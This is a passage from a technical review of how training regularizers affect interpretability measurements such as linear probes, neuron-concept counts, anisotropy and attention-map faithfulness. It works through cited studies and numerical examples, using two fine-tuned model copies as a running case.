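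$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - W_{\text{rev}}\,z - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2}.$$

Here $W_{\text{rev}}$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting weights and offset. A value near 1 means most of the variation in the activations is a linear function of the two variables. A low value means the variables account for only a small part of that variation, even if a probe can predict the variables perfectly.

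| Network with 1,024 activations | Probe $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay of 1 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Kutluozen and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the final layer needs large weights to recover a variable from a low-variance direction. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training moves the variables to directions with more variance. A probe with its own penalty on large weights would also benefit from this shift, which may partly explain why decay raised probe accuracy in the language models.

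In this simulation, the variables the network had been trained to predict came to dominate its activations. If weight decay had the same effect in copy B, the decision about which reviews to answer would dominate that model's activations. Sentiment would become more prominent only to the extent that it is related to that decision, and unrelated properties might become harder to extract.

### Regularizers that preserve earlier learning

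Earlier research on fine-tuning treated such narrowing as a fault. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, defined representational collapse as the degradation, during fine-tuning, of pretrained representations that are useful for many tasks. They wanted to limit how far each update moves the representations, an approach known as a trust region. Their regularizer, R3F, approximates it by adding a little noise $z$ to the input vectors $x$ and charging for any change in the output probabilities $p$:

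$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, \big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+z)) + \mathrm{KL}(p(x+z)\,\|\,p(x))\big].$$

A variant, R4F, also limits how much the final classification layer can amplify a change in its input.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, froze it, and trained a new linear layer on it for each of six other language tasks. On every task, one of their two methods gave the best result and standard fine-tuning gave the worst. They also trained a model on four tasks in succession and probed it for the first task after each stage. Probe performance fell after standard fine-tuning but stayed much steadier with their method.

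Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, ran the same kind of test more widely. They fine-tuned BERT-large on one of eight tasks and then trained a linear layer for each of twelve others. Their own regularizer, REPINA, penalises changes in the activations:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \min_{\phi} \sum_x \lVert f_{\text{pre}}(x) - \phi(f_{\text{fine}}(x)) \rVert^2.$$

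The functions $f_{\text{pre}}$ and $f_{\text{fine}}$ give the activations before and during fine-tuning. In one version, $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, so the activations have to stay close to their original values. In another, $\phi$ is a small neural network, so the activations may change as long as the network can recover the original activations. The table gives average scores on the twelve other tasks.

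| Fine-tuning method | Average over eight first tasks | After entailment (MNLI) | After film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.4 | 36.3 | 45.2 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 43.0 | 44.5 |
| Penalty on changes in the weights | 43.2 | 41.3 | 43.3 |
| Top layers reset before training | 44.0 | 52.5 | 42.0 |
| REPINA, activations stay close | 48.1 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| REPINA, activations stay recoverable | 47.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 |

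On average, R3F no longer had an advantage over standard fine-tuning. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the studies used different models and Razdaibiedina and colleagues trained on at most 10,000 examples per task, but it shows that the benefit depends on the set-up. The first task also matters, since resetting the top layers gave the highest score of all methods after training on entailment and the lowest after training on film reviews. Testing only one of these tasks would have led to the wrong general conclusion about that method.

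REPINA's good probe results are partly due to its penalty, which rewards the model for keeping its original activations, or at least keeping them recoverable. The probes then test for information that the original activations contained. More generally, a probe used as a training target is no longer an independent measure of the model.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues also measured how evenly the activations spread over different directions, and took concentration in a few directions as a sign of collapse. Kutluozen and colleagues would take it as a sign of a clean linear representation if the dominant directions matched the variables of interest. Spread did not predict the probe results well. The version of REPINA that keeps activations recoverable had almost the same spread over the ten main directions as standard fine-tuning (91 against 92 on Razdaibiedina and colleagues' scale), but its probe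 scores were nearly eight points higher.

If a penalty of this kind explains B's lead, B may have kept more of the information in the pretrained model, whether or not it uses that information to choose reviews. That could help someone reuse B for another task, but it gives no reason to think that B's decisions are easier to understand.

### Counting neurons that match concepts

Probes combine all the entries of an activation, so they don't show whether single neurons have a recognisable meaning. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured this directly in image classifiers. For each unit in a layer, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with areas that people had labelled as "lamp", "sky", "striped" and many other concepts. The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the overlap divided by the combined area,

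$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|},$$

where $M_k$ is the region marked for the unit and $L_c$ the area labelled with the concept. If a unit marks 400 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 600, and 100 belong to both, the score is $100/900 = 0.11$. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04, and summarised a layer by the number of different concepts that had a detector.

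They then trained variants of AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise types of scene. The original version, which used dropout in its final layers, was 50.0% accurate. Without dropout, accuracy was 49.2%, and the network had more detectors for textures but fewer for objects. With batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, accuracy rose to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. Three further runs of the original version from different random starting points gave similar numbers of detectors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

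A separate experiment showed that the number of detectors can fall without any change in what the network computes. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, which removed 80% of the distinct detectors. Replacing the rest of the network, $g$, with $g(Q^\top r)$, where $r$ is the rotated output, undoes the rotation, so every prediction stays the same. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. The follow-up paper *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that rotation also significantly reduced the number of detectors in two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would explain why networks trained with it have fewer detectors, but they didn't test this.

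Linear probes would miss such a difference, because without a penalty they give the original and the rotated layer the same score. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, found a similar problem with CKA, a popular measure of similarity between representations. His own measure splits the activation's entries into two random halves and checks whether the same examples are close together in both. Rotating one representation left CKA at its maximum of 1.000, while his measure fell from 0.903 to near zero. Good models can also score low on his measure. DINOv2, a family of image models that does very well on new tasks, was in the bottom quarter of 170 models on five of six datasets.

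For language models, *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) measured how many neurons a probe needs to predict grammatical properties such as tense and number. Across 36 languages, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough on average, and adding more helped little. The probe almost always needed fewer with the older fastText vectors, so concentrating a property in few neurons isn't a sign of a more advanced model. Such concentration may still make a person's work easier, since there are fewer neurons to examine.

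The team could apply this test to A and B, but should choose neurons by how well they predict sentiment on held-out reviews, rather than by the size of their weights in a linear probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that ranking neurons by weight size is sensitive to the neurons' variance, the correlations between them and the probe's regularization. The fine-tuning regularizer could affect the variance and correlations even if sentiment were no more concentrated in one copy than in the other.

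### When one model has smaller activations

The size of the activations can produce a gap between two models that contain exactly the same signal. Suppose that each model has one activation with a correlation of 0.8 with a target of variance 1, but the activation is ten times smaller in the second model. A ridge probe gives it the weight $w = \mathrm{cov}/(\mathrm{var} + \lambda/n)$, as in the earlier derivation. The share of the target's variance that the probe explains is then

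$$R^2 = 2w\,\mathrm{cov} - w^2\,\mathrm{var}.$$

With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the results are as follows:

| | Larger activations | Smaller activations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Probe weight | 0.8 / 1.01 = 0.792 | 0.08 / 0.02 = 4 |
| Variance explained | 64% | 48% |

The smaller activation needs a weight of 8 to explain 64% of the variance, but the penalty keeps it at 4. Making activations ten times smaller has the same effect as making the penalty a hundred times larger.

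In this example, the predictions from the smaller activation are too close to the average, but they still rank the examples correctly. A classifier that only checks whether the score is above average would make the same decisions in both models. With many activations, accuracy can change too, because the penalty weakens directions with little variance more than others. The gap may also be meaningless for the model itself, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a stream that is smaller overall may work just as well.

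A common remedy is to standardize the activations by subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both models in the example then have an activation of variance 1, and the probe explains 64% in each. But standardizing also removes differences in size between the entries of a single model, and some of these differences help the probe.

In the earlier example, the useful direction had variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and the unrelated direction had variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. With 100 examples and $\lambda = 10$, the ridge probe gave them weights of 0.244 and 0.010. If each direction is a single entry of the activation and the team standardizes before fitting the probe, both variances become 1, the covariances become 0.5 and 0.1, and the weights become $0.5/1.1 = 0.455$ and $0.1/1.1 = 0.091$. In the original units, these weights are 0.23 and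 9.1, so the unrelated direction dominates the probe again.

Such directions occur in real networks. In the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, the activations had a variance of about 0.00000001 along the unregularized probe's direction, which the network hardly uses, and 5.1 along the direction of a well-chosen ridge probe.

Dividing all of a model's activations at a layer by one number, such as their root mean square, avoids this problem because it removes the difference in overall size but keeps the relative sizes of the entries. A researcher can also repeat the comparison with several penalties. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a check on TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Probe accuracy jumped by 0.29 to 0.32 between layers 8 and 9 for every penalty, although the strongest penalty was 10,000 times larger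 than the weakest. If B still led A across a similar range of penalties, a difference in scale would be unlikely to explain the lead.

### Activations that all point the same way

In many models, the activations for unrelated texts point in similar directions, a property known as anisotropy. A large component shared by all activations is enough to cause it. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every entry gives $(11, 10)$ and $(10, 11)$, whose similarity is 0.995, although the difference between the vectors is unchanged.

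Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured anisotropy as the average similarity between activations for twenty neutral sentences. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.997 across twelve language models. Jeong then compared how the models arranged 21 emotions, using the similarities between the vectors for each pair of emotions. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, which had the highest anisotropy, seemed unlike every other model, with correlations of around 0.2. Its correlation with its own fine-tuned version was 0.19, whereas the base and fine-tuned versions of the other five models correlated at 0.92 or more. Some of Gemma's later layers were numerically unstable at the precision used, which may have added to its anisotropy.

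Jeong concludes that cosine-based comparisons are unreliable for such a model, and that rescaling its similarity table cannot fix them, because a correlation doesn't change when one set of numbers is shifted or multiplied by a constant. He recommends reporting each model's anisotropy next to the comparison so that readers can recognise unreliable cases.

Linear probes are less vulnerable to a shift shared by all activations. If a regularizer adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, a probe can keep its predictions the same by changing its offset from $b$ to $b - Wc$. This works only if the probe has an offset and its penalty doesn't apply to that offset. Subtracting each model's average activation before training the probe removes the shared component even when these conditions aren't met. Subtraction doesn't help if the activations vary strongly along a few directions and the probed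 property lies along others, because the problem is then relative scale. The appropriate check in that case is again to train probes with a range of penalties.

### Representations of different sizes

A and B have the same number of activations per token, but many comparisons involve models of different widths. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) warns that shorter vectors may reach their highest accuracy with simpler probes, and so look better than longer ones if the researcher tries only simple probes. It advises comparing representations of equal size where possible and using probes that range widely in complexity.

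Probes can also score higher on the larger model just because it is wider. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, probes recovered the two variables from an untrained network almost perfectly once it had about 100 activations. An untrained network's activations are random nonlinear functions of the input, and with enough of them, some weighted sum will come close to almost any smooth target. Probing an untrained network of the same width shows how much of a score comes from width alone.

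The number of detectors also depends on width. When Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's final layers with a simpler design and tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, they found many more detectors, although accuracy was half a point lower. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Reporting the share of units that detect something, as well as the number, would make layers of different widths easier to compare.

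A sparsity penalty can make models with the same architecture differ in how many activations they use. If B used only 300 of its 4,096 activations on these reviews and A used all of them, a probe on B would have far fewer weights to fit. The team has 1,600 training reviews, so an unpenalised probe on A could fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, and might then do poorly on new reviews. Adding training reviews until both scores level off would show whether A's lower score came from a shortage of data.

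### When both probes are nearly perfect

Once probing accuracy nears its 100% ceiling, two models may score the same despite differences the probe no longer detects. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports this problem in OLMo-2 1B over the first 36,000 steps of pretraining. Probes that separate sentences with a morally loaded word from neutral ones reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed near that level afterwards.

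To address this, he adds random noise to the activations and measures how much the trained probe can tolerate. He tests five noise levels, from 0.1 to 10, and records the lowest one at which accuracy drops below 60%. A high value means that the two classes are far apart, that many activations carry the same information, or both.

Reblitz-Richardson also used this measure on fine-tuned models. He trained copies of one model on stories with a moral, on plain statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on general text. Probe accuracy was nearly equal at 74%, 75% and 75%. Average noise tolerance was 5.6 after the plain statements, and 6.9 and 7.4 after the other two. The size of this difference is uncertain because he tested only five noise levels and scored every layer that withstood the highest level as 10.

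The measure is again sensitive to scale, because the same noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. In OLMo-2, activations grew about eightfold from the early to the late layers. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but only about twice as much once Reblitz-Richardson expressed the noise relative to the activations' size. He considers the uncorrected measure adequate within a single layer, where he assumes the scale is fixed. That assumption is risky when comparing models with different regularizers, since their activations may differ in size even at the same layer.

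Measuring description length is another way to avoid the ceiling effect, because description length also depends on how many examples a probe needs to become accurate. A harder set of test reviews, with irony or mixed opinions, would lower both scores, so any difference between them could show.

The opposite problem arises at the bottom of the scale. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' study, probes on Latin words had learned almost nothing despite averaging slightly over 65% accuracy, since always guessing the most common label also gives 65%.

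### Choosing the layer

The team compared A and B at layer 12. If A's regularizer moved sentiment to a later layer, probes might reach 91% on both copies, at layer 12 in B and layer 14 in A. A larger shift occurred in Jeong's study, where the layer that best separated the emotions moved from layer 9 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B to layer 15 in the fine-tuned version. In three of the other five model families, the best layer didn't change.

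Using each model's best layer solves one problem and creates another. Suppose that a model has 24 layers, all with a true probe accuracy of 86%, and that the team tests each on 400 reviews. Each measurement then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14 / 400} = 0.017,$$

or 1.7 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 24 scores would exceed the true value by about 3.4 points on average. The real excess is smaller, because all layers see the same reviews and their errors are similar. It also differs between models. A model with many equally good layers has more chances of a lucky score than one with a single clear peak.

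Reblitz-Richardson found that the highest-scoring layer changed when he retrained the same probes from different random starting points, so he treats his results about peak layers as exploratory. The team could avoid the bias by choosing the best layer for each copy on one set of reviews and measuring accuracy on another. Plotting accuracy for every layer is more informative. Han and colleagues did this, so their main finding doesn't depend on a favourable choice of layer.

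### Differences between random seeds

Fine-tuning the same model twice with the same regularizer doesn't give the same activations, because the order of the examples and the starting weights of the new output layer are random. Bau and colleagues still found similar numbers of detectors in repeated runs, but how much erasing a property hurt performance varied widely between Jiang's fine-tuning runs.

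The probe has its own random starting weights. Reblitz-Richardson tested when moral distinctions that depend on several words first become detectable during pretraining. The first detectable step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 across four random seeds.

With one copy per regularizer, the team cannot separate the effect of the regularizer from chance. If probe accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across fine-tuning runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points, so a 5-point gap would be unremarkable even if the regularizers had no effect. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.9 points, and a 5-point gap would be fairly strong evidence of an effect.

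Adding test reviews makes the score of one copy more precise, but only more runs can show how other copies with the same regularizer would turn out. The same caution applies to the result from Han and colleagues, who report no repeated pretraining runs with different seeds. A similar trend in five groups of models gives their result some support, although two of those groups contain only three or four models each.

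### Models that are not equally good at the task

Stronger regularization often changes how well a model performs its fine-tuning task, and this alone may change probe scores. Both versions of REPINA raised average performance on the fine-tuning tasks as well as on the later probes. On one fine-tuning task, a set of science questions, standard fine-tuning reached 71.6% and the two versions reached 93.7% and 94.8%. A model that has learned its task poorly may also have less useful activations for other tasks, so comparing probe scores in such cases is partly comparing successful and unsuccessful training. Razdaibiedina and colleagues excluded runs that did no better than guessing the most common label, but this removes only the clearest failures.

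The usual remedy is to compare models with equal performance. A researcher can train several models with each regularizer, at different strengths, and plot probe accuracy against task accuracy. If the points for one regularizer lie above those for the other at the same task accuracy, task performance doesn't explain the difference in probe accuracy. Stopping each run at the same task accuracy takes less compute, but the models will then have trained for different numbers of steps, and Mehrafarin and colleagues found that this can itself change probe scores considerably.

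A and B are equally accurate at deciding which reviews staff should answer, so the team has met this condition for that task and those reviews. The two copies may still differ on other measures. In the long OLMo-2 runs, for example, the model with weight decay of 1.0 did worse than the one with 0.1 on general benchmarks but better after fine-tuning. A and B may also make different mistakes. If B errs mostly on positive reviews and A errs on both positive and negative ones, their decisions are related to sentiment to different degrees, and a sentiment probe may detect that difference instead of a difference in how the copies represent sentiment. Comparing the probes only on reviews where both copies make the same decision would reduce this effect.

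## Attention maps across differently regularized models

Some regularizers are meant to make attention maps easier to interpret. Studies have judged them by different measures, such as how strongly predictions depend on the attention weights, whether the weights agree with other estimates of a word's importance, and how many heads a task needs. A regularizer can improve one of these measures and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

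### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, started from the LSTM classifiers of the 2019 dispute over attention. An LSTM trained only to classify texts has little reason to preserve each word in the hidden state at that word's position. Tutek and Šnajder suspected that this weakens the link between an attention weight and the word it appears over. They therefore penalised the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of its input word:

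$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ the strength of the penalty. They also tried appending the embedding to the hidden state, adding it to the hidden state, and training the LSTM to predict masked words as a second task. To test the results, they randomly permuted each text's attention weights and recorded how far the F1 score fell.

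| Method | SST, F1 | SST, drop after permutation | IMDb, F1 | IMDb, drop after permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added regularizer | 84.2 | 5.0 | 88.3 | 13.4 |
| Embedding appended | 83.7 | 4.7 | 88.3 | 14.0 |
| Tying penalty | 83.5 | 18.0 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Masked-word prediction | 82.8 | 15.6 | 87.5 | 26.5 |

The tying penalty made predictions on the short film reviews (SST) more than three times as sensitive to permutation, at a cost of 0.7 points in F1. The reason lies in the last step of the model. Its classifier is linear and the weights add to 1, so the final score is a weighted average of the scores that each position would receive alone:

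$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t + b).$$

If three positions have scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 and attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the final score is 2.02. Reversing the weights lowers it only to 1.90, because each hidden state already contains the classification of the whole text. If the scores are 3.0, 0 and −0.5 instead, reversing the weights lowers the final score from 2.05 to −0.05 and changes the predicted class.

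In Tutek and Šnajder's models without the tying penalty, most positions in an example review gave nearly the same probability as the final prediction. With the penalty, the probability at neutral words stayed close to 0.5. The average probability across positions fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from 0.89 to 0.62 on news articles.

Keeping the word in the hidden state isn't enough to produce this effect. Adding the embedding to the hidden state raised the estimated mutual information between the two from 2.3 to 5.1 on SST, slightly more than the tying penalty did (4.9). But its results under permutation were similar to those of appending the embedding, which hardly changed the model's sensitivity. The tying penalty also discourages the hidden state from carrying information about the rest of the text.

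### Whether fragility is evidence of faithfulness

Tutek and Šnajder treat fragility, or sensitivity to changed attention weights, as an argument for interpretability, because fewer alternative sets of weights fit the same prediction. This answers one of Jain and Wallace's objections, that attention weights cannot explain an output that never changes when the weights are permuted. A fragile model's output does change, so its weights meet this minimum requirement for an explanation.

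Passing the permutation test shows only that the output depends on how the hidden states are weighted, not that the highest weights belong to the words that matter most. A model could depend heavily on its attention weights and still give a high weight to "the" because the hidden state at that position contains information about "refund". The tying penalty makes it less likely that information moves between positions in this way, but the permutation test does not detect it when it happens.

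F1 can also exaggerate the damage. On the anemia data, giving all positions equal weight lowered one tied model's F1 from 91.0 to 0. An F1 of zero means the model identified no positive case correctly. This can happen when all scores shift below the decision threshold, even if they still rank the patients well. Measuring the change in AUC as well would distinguish a shift in scores from a real loss of information.

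Another concern is that permutation creates combinations of weights and hidden states that the model never met in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require two things of a faithful explanation:

- Agreement: the importance scores predict how much the output changes under a given intervention.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention produces.

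The permutation test meets neither requirement. It shows that the output changed but does not compare the size of the change with a prediction from the weights, and none of these models was trained on permuted weights. A better test would be to train both models with words randomly masked, then mask one word at a time and check whether that word's attention weight predicts how much the output changes.

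Fragility also depends on the texts and the architecture. Tutek and Šnajder note that models for longer texts were naturally more fragile. In a preliminary experiment on SST without an added regularizer, the drop after permuting the attention weights shrank from 5.0 points with one LSTM layer to 0.7 with three. With the tying penalty, it fell only from 18.0 to 13.9. On the longer IMDb reviews, however, the tied model's drop halved, from 43.3 to 21.3. In a transformer such as A or B, attention mixes information across tokens in every layer, so permuting all the attention weights would probably damage both copies so badly that we would learn little from the size of the drop.

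Another problem is that Tutek and Šnajder count attention as faithful if most of it falls on words a human reader would judge relevant to the task, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. If a model had learned to recognise negative reviews by a product's name, an accurate map would highlight the name and so would not count as faithful under this definition.

### Making the hidden states more diverse

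Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, addressed the same weakness without requiring hidden states to resemble their words. They measured how closely a text's hidden states point in the same direction by their conicity,

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h}),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state, and added a multiple of it to the training loss. In a second design, they changed the LSTM itself so that each new hidden state is perpendicular to the average of the earlier ones.

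The lowest conicity one can reasonably expect depends on text length. Each of $T$ perpendicular vectors of equal magnitude has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{T}$ with their average. This gives 0.24 for 17 words and 0.07 for 234, the average lengths of SST and IMDb reviews in Tutek and Šnajder's data. Mohankumar and colleagues report 0.25 and 0.08 for random vectors on these datasets, so the conicity penalty left the LSTM's hidden states about as spread out as random vectors.

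The table compares the standard LSTM with the penalised one. The last two columns give the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, diverse (%) | Conicity, standard | Conicity, diverse | Correlation, standard | Correlation, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDb | 89.5 | 88.5 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
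| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 95.4 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 78.2 | 77.0 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 63.1 | 58.2 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Lower conicity alone is not evidence of better attention maps, because subtracting one fixed vector from every hidden state can lower it sharply, as it can anisotropy. The attention weights add to 1, so the classifier can cancel this shift by changing its offset, and permuting the weights then has the same effect on the output as before.

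Interventions provide stronger evidence. Permuting the attention weights changed the diverse model's output substantially but barely changed the standard model's on several datasets. When Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention, the diverse model's decision also changed sooner than the standard model's. Question answering was an exception, because the standard model already attended to the answer words and its decision changed quickly once they were removed.

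The diverse model's maps also looked more sensible. On Yelp reviews, the standard model gave punctuation 28.6% of its attention, while the diverse model gave it only 3.1%. A more sensible-looking map isn't necessarily more faithful. On the entailment data, annotators preferred the diverse model's map for 62% of the examples, but its attention agreed less well with gradients than the standard model's did. Gradients aren't a definitive measure of importance either, so this disagreement doesn't settle which map is more faithful. It does show that a regularizer can make maps more convincing to people without improving their agreement with another measure of importance.

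Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a generator to select a small set of words that was enough for each model's prediction, then measured how much attention those words received. Their share of attention was higher in the diverse model than in the standard model on all eight text classification datasets, but the selected sets differed in size. On Amazon reviews, the selected words made up 16.2% of the text and received 34.6% of the attention in the standard model, compared with 24.0% of the text and 39.6% of the attention in the diverse model. The selected words therefore received 2.1 times as much attention as they would under an even spread in the standard model, but 1.7 times as much in the diverse model.

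### Sparser weights over the same scores

Another approach is to make the attention weights sparse, so that a map highlights only a few positions. The softmax can't do this fully because it never produces an exact zero. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, replaced it with functions that can. One of them, sparsegen, turns scores $z$ into weights by solving

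$$\min_{p}\; \lVert p - z \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert p \rVert^2,$$

where the entries of $p$ must be nonnegative and add to 1. (The general version may transform the scores first.) A larger $\lambda$, which must stay below 1, gives sparser weights. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives a simpler function called sparsemax.

In the earlier example, the row for "good" had scores of 2 for "not", 0 for "very" and 1 for "good". The same scores give these weights:

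| Function | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Sparsegen, $\lambda = -3$ | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Sparsegen, $\lambda = -1$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The map becomes much cleaner from one row to the next, although the scores are identical.

Meister and colleagues trained LSTMs and small two-layer transformers to classify film reviews and newsgroup posts. They computed two sets of gradients, one for the input words and one for the hidden states to which the attention weights apply. The table shows the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between attention and each set.

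| Model | Input words, IMDb | Input words, SST | Hidden states, IMDb | Hidden states, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention identified the influential hidden states very well in the LSTMs, partly because the gradient for a hidden state includes its attention weight as a factor. For the input words, sparsity lowered the correlation between attention and influence in the transformers and had mixed effects on it in the LSTMs.

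Hidden states and words diverge because each hidden state draws on many words, as Jain and Wallace suspected. Meister and colleagues measured this with a normalised entropy that is 0 if one word determines a hidden state and 1 if all words influence it equally. The average entropies ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparsemax changed them little in most cases.

### A correlation that contradicts the text

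Meister and colleagues also examined whether models with sparser attention rely on fewer input words. They computed the entropy of the words' gradient-based importance scores, which is low when a few words dominate, and correlated it with the sparsity parameter $\lambda$.

| Model | IMDb | Newsgroup posts | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

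All six correlations between $\lambda$ and entropy are negative. A larger $\lambda$ means sparser attention, so entropy fell and influence became more concentrated as attention became sparser. But the paper concludes from these numbers that entropy increases with sparsity. Either the signs in the table or this interpretation must be wrong, unless the table uses a different convention for $\lambda$ from the paper's definition.

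The error affects only part of the paper's conclusion. If the table is right, it contradicts the suggestion that sparse attention spreads influence over more words. But the table reports rank correlations, which measure how consistent a trend is, regardless of its size. If entropy fell steadily from 0.95 to 0.94, the correlation would be −1 even though entropy had barely changed. Meister and colleagues report that entropy remained high in every setting, so their finding that sparse attention did not single out a small set of influential words can still hold.

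They conclude more broadly that sparsity may make attention less suitable for explaining a model, and that nobody should assume sparsity helps without further evidence. The falling correlation between attention and word importance on IMDb supports this, but the six correlations with entropy do not. They also mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention made explanations more useful by another measure.

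### Sparsity when the relevant part is known

Gradients are an imperfect standard for judging attention, so Pandey and colleagues also tested sparse attention on their tasks where the relevant segment is known. In these tests, the nine segments were small photographs, and the model had to classify the relevant one as a car, a plane or a bird. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Weights | Task accuracy (%) | Highest weight on the relevant photograph (%) | Entropy of the weights |
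|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 1.03 |
| Softmax with a penalty on entropy | 94.8 | 80.0 | 0.81 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 0.49 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 1.06 |

Sparsemax improved the focus by almost 12 points. The entropy penalty also made the weights more concentrated but left the focus unchanged. Spherical softmax, which divides each squared score by the sum of the squares, matched sparsemax's focus even though its entropy was slightly higher than ordinary softmax's. Concentration alone was therefore not enough to tell which model attended to the right photograph.

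The advantage of sparsemax also disappeared when the model averaged processed features instead of raw photographs. The relevant photograph received the highest weight in 86.2% of cases with softmax and 85.5% with sparsemax. On a synthetic dataset with unprocessed inputs, the figures were 77.8% with softmax and 77.1% with sparsemax. Sparsity can improve focus, but the benefit depends on the weighting function and on what is being weighted.

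The model averages raw photographs, so each attention weight belongs to one photograph and a better attention map points directly to the relevant input. In Meister and colleagues' work, the hidden states already contained information from one another before the attention step. The team's case is closer to theirs, because a transformer has already mixed information between the review words by its middle layers.

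### Removing links throughout a transformer

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied sparsity to every attention layer of a pretrained transformer. Their method adds a gate to each link, or edge, between two token positions. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 if position $i$ can receive information from position $j$, and 0 otherwise. During training, the model draws it at random with a probability that depends on the query and key:

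$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \big[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top / \sqrt{d_k})\big]\,V.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the product of query and key into a probability, and $\odot$ multiplies each attention weight by its gate. If the row for "good" has weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 and only the gate for "not" is open, the head moves only the value vector of "not", multiplied by 0.67, because the remaining weight isn't scaled up to 1.

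The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of their probabilities. For products of 2, 0 and 1, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.73, so this row adds 2.11 to the penalty. Lowering a product to −6 would cut that link's contribution to about 0.002. Without a further condition, training could close every gate and ruin the model, so Draye and colleagues placed a limit $\tau$ on its loss in predicting the next token:

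$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau.$$

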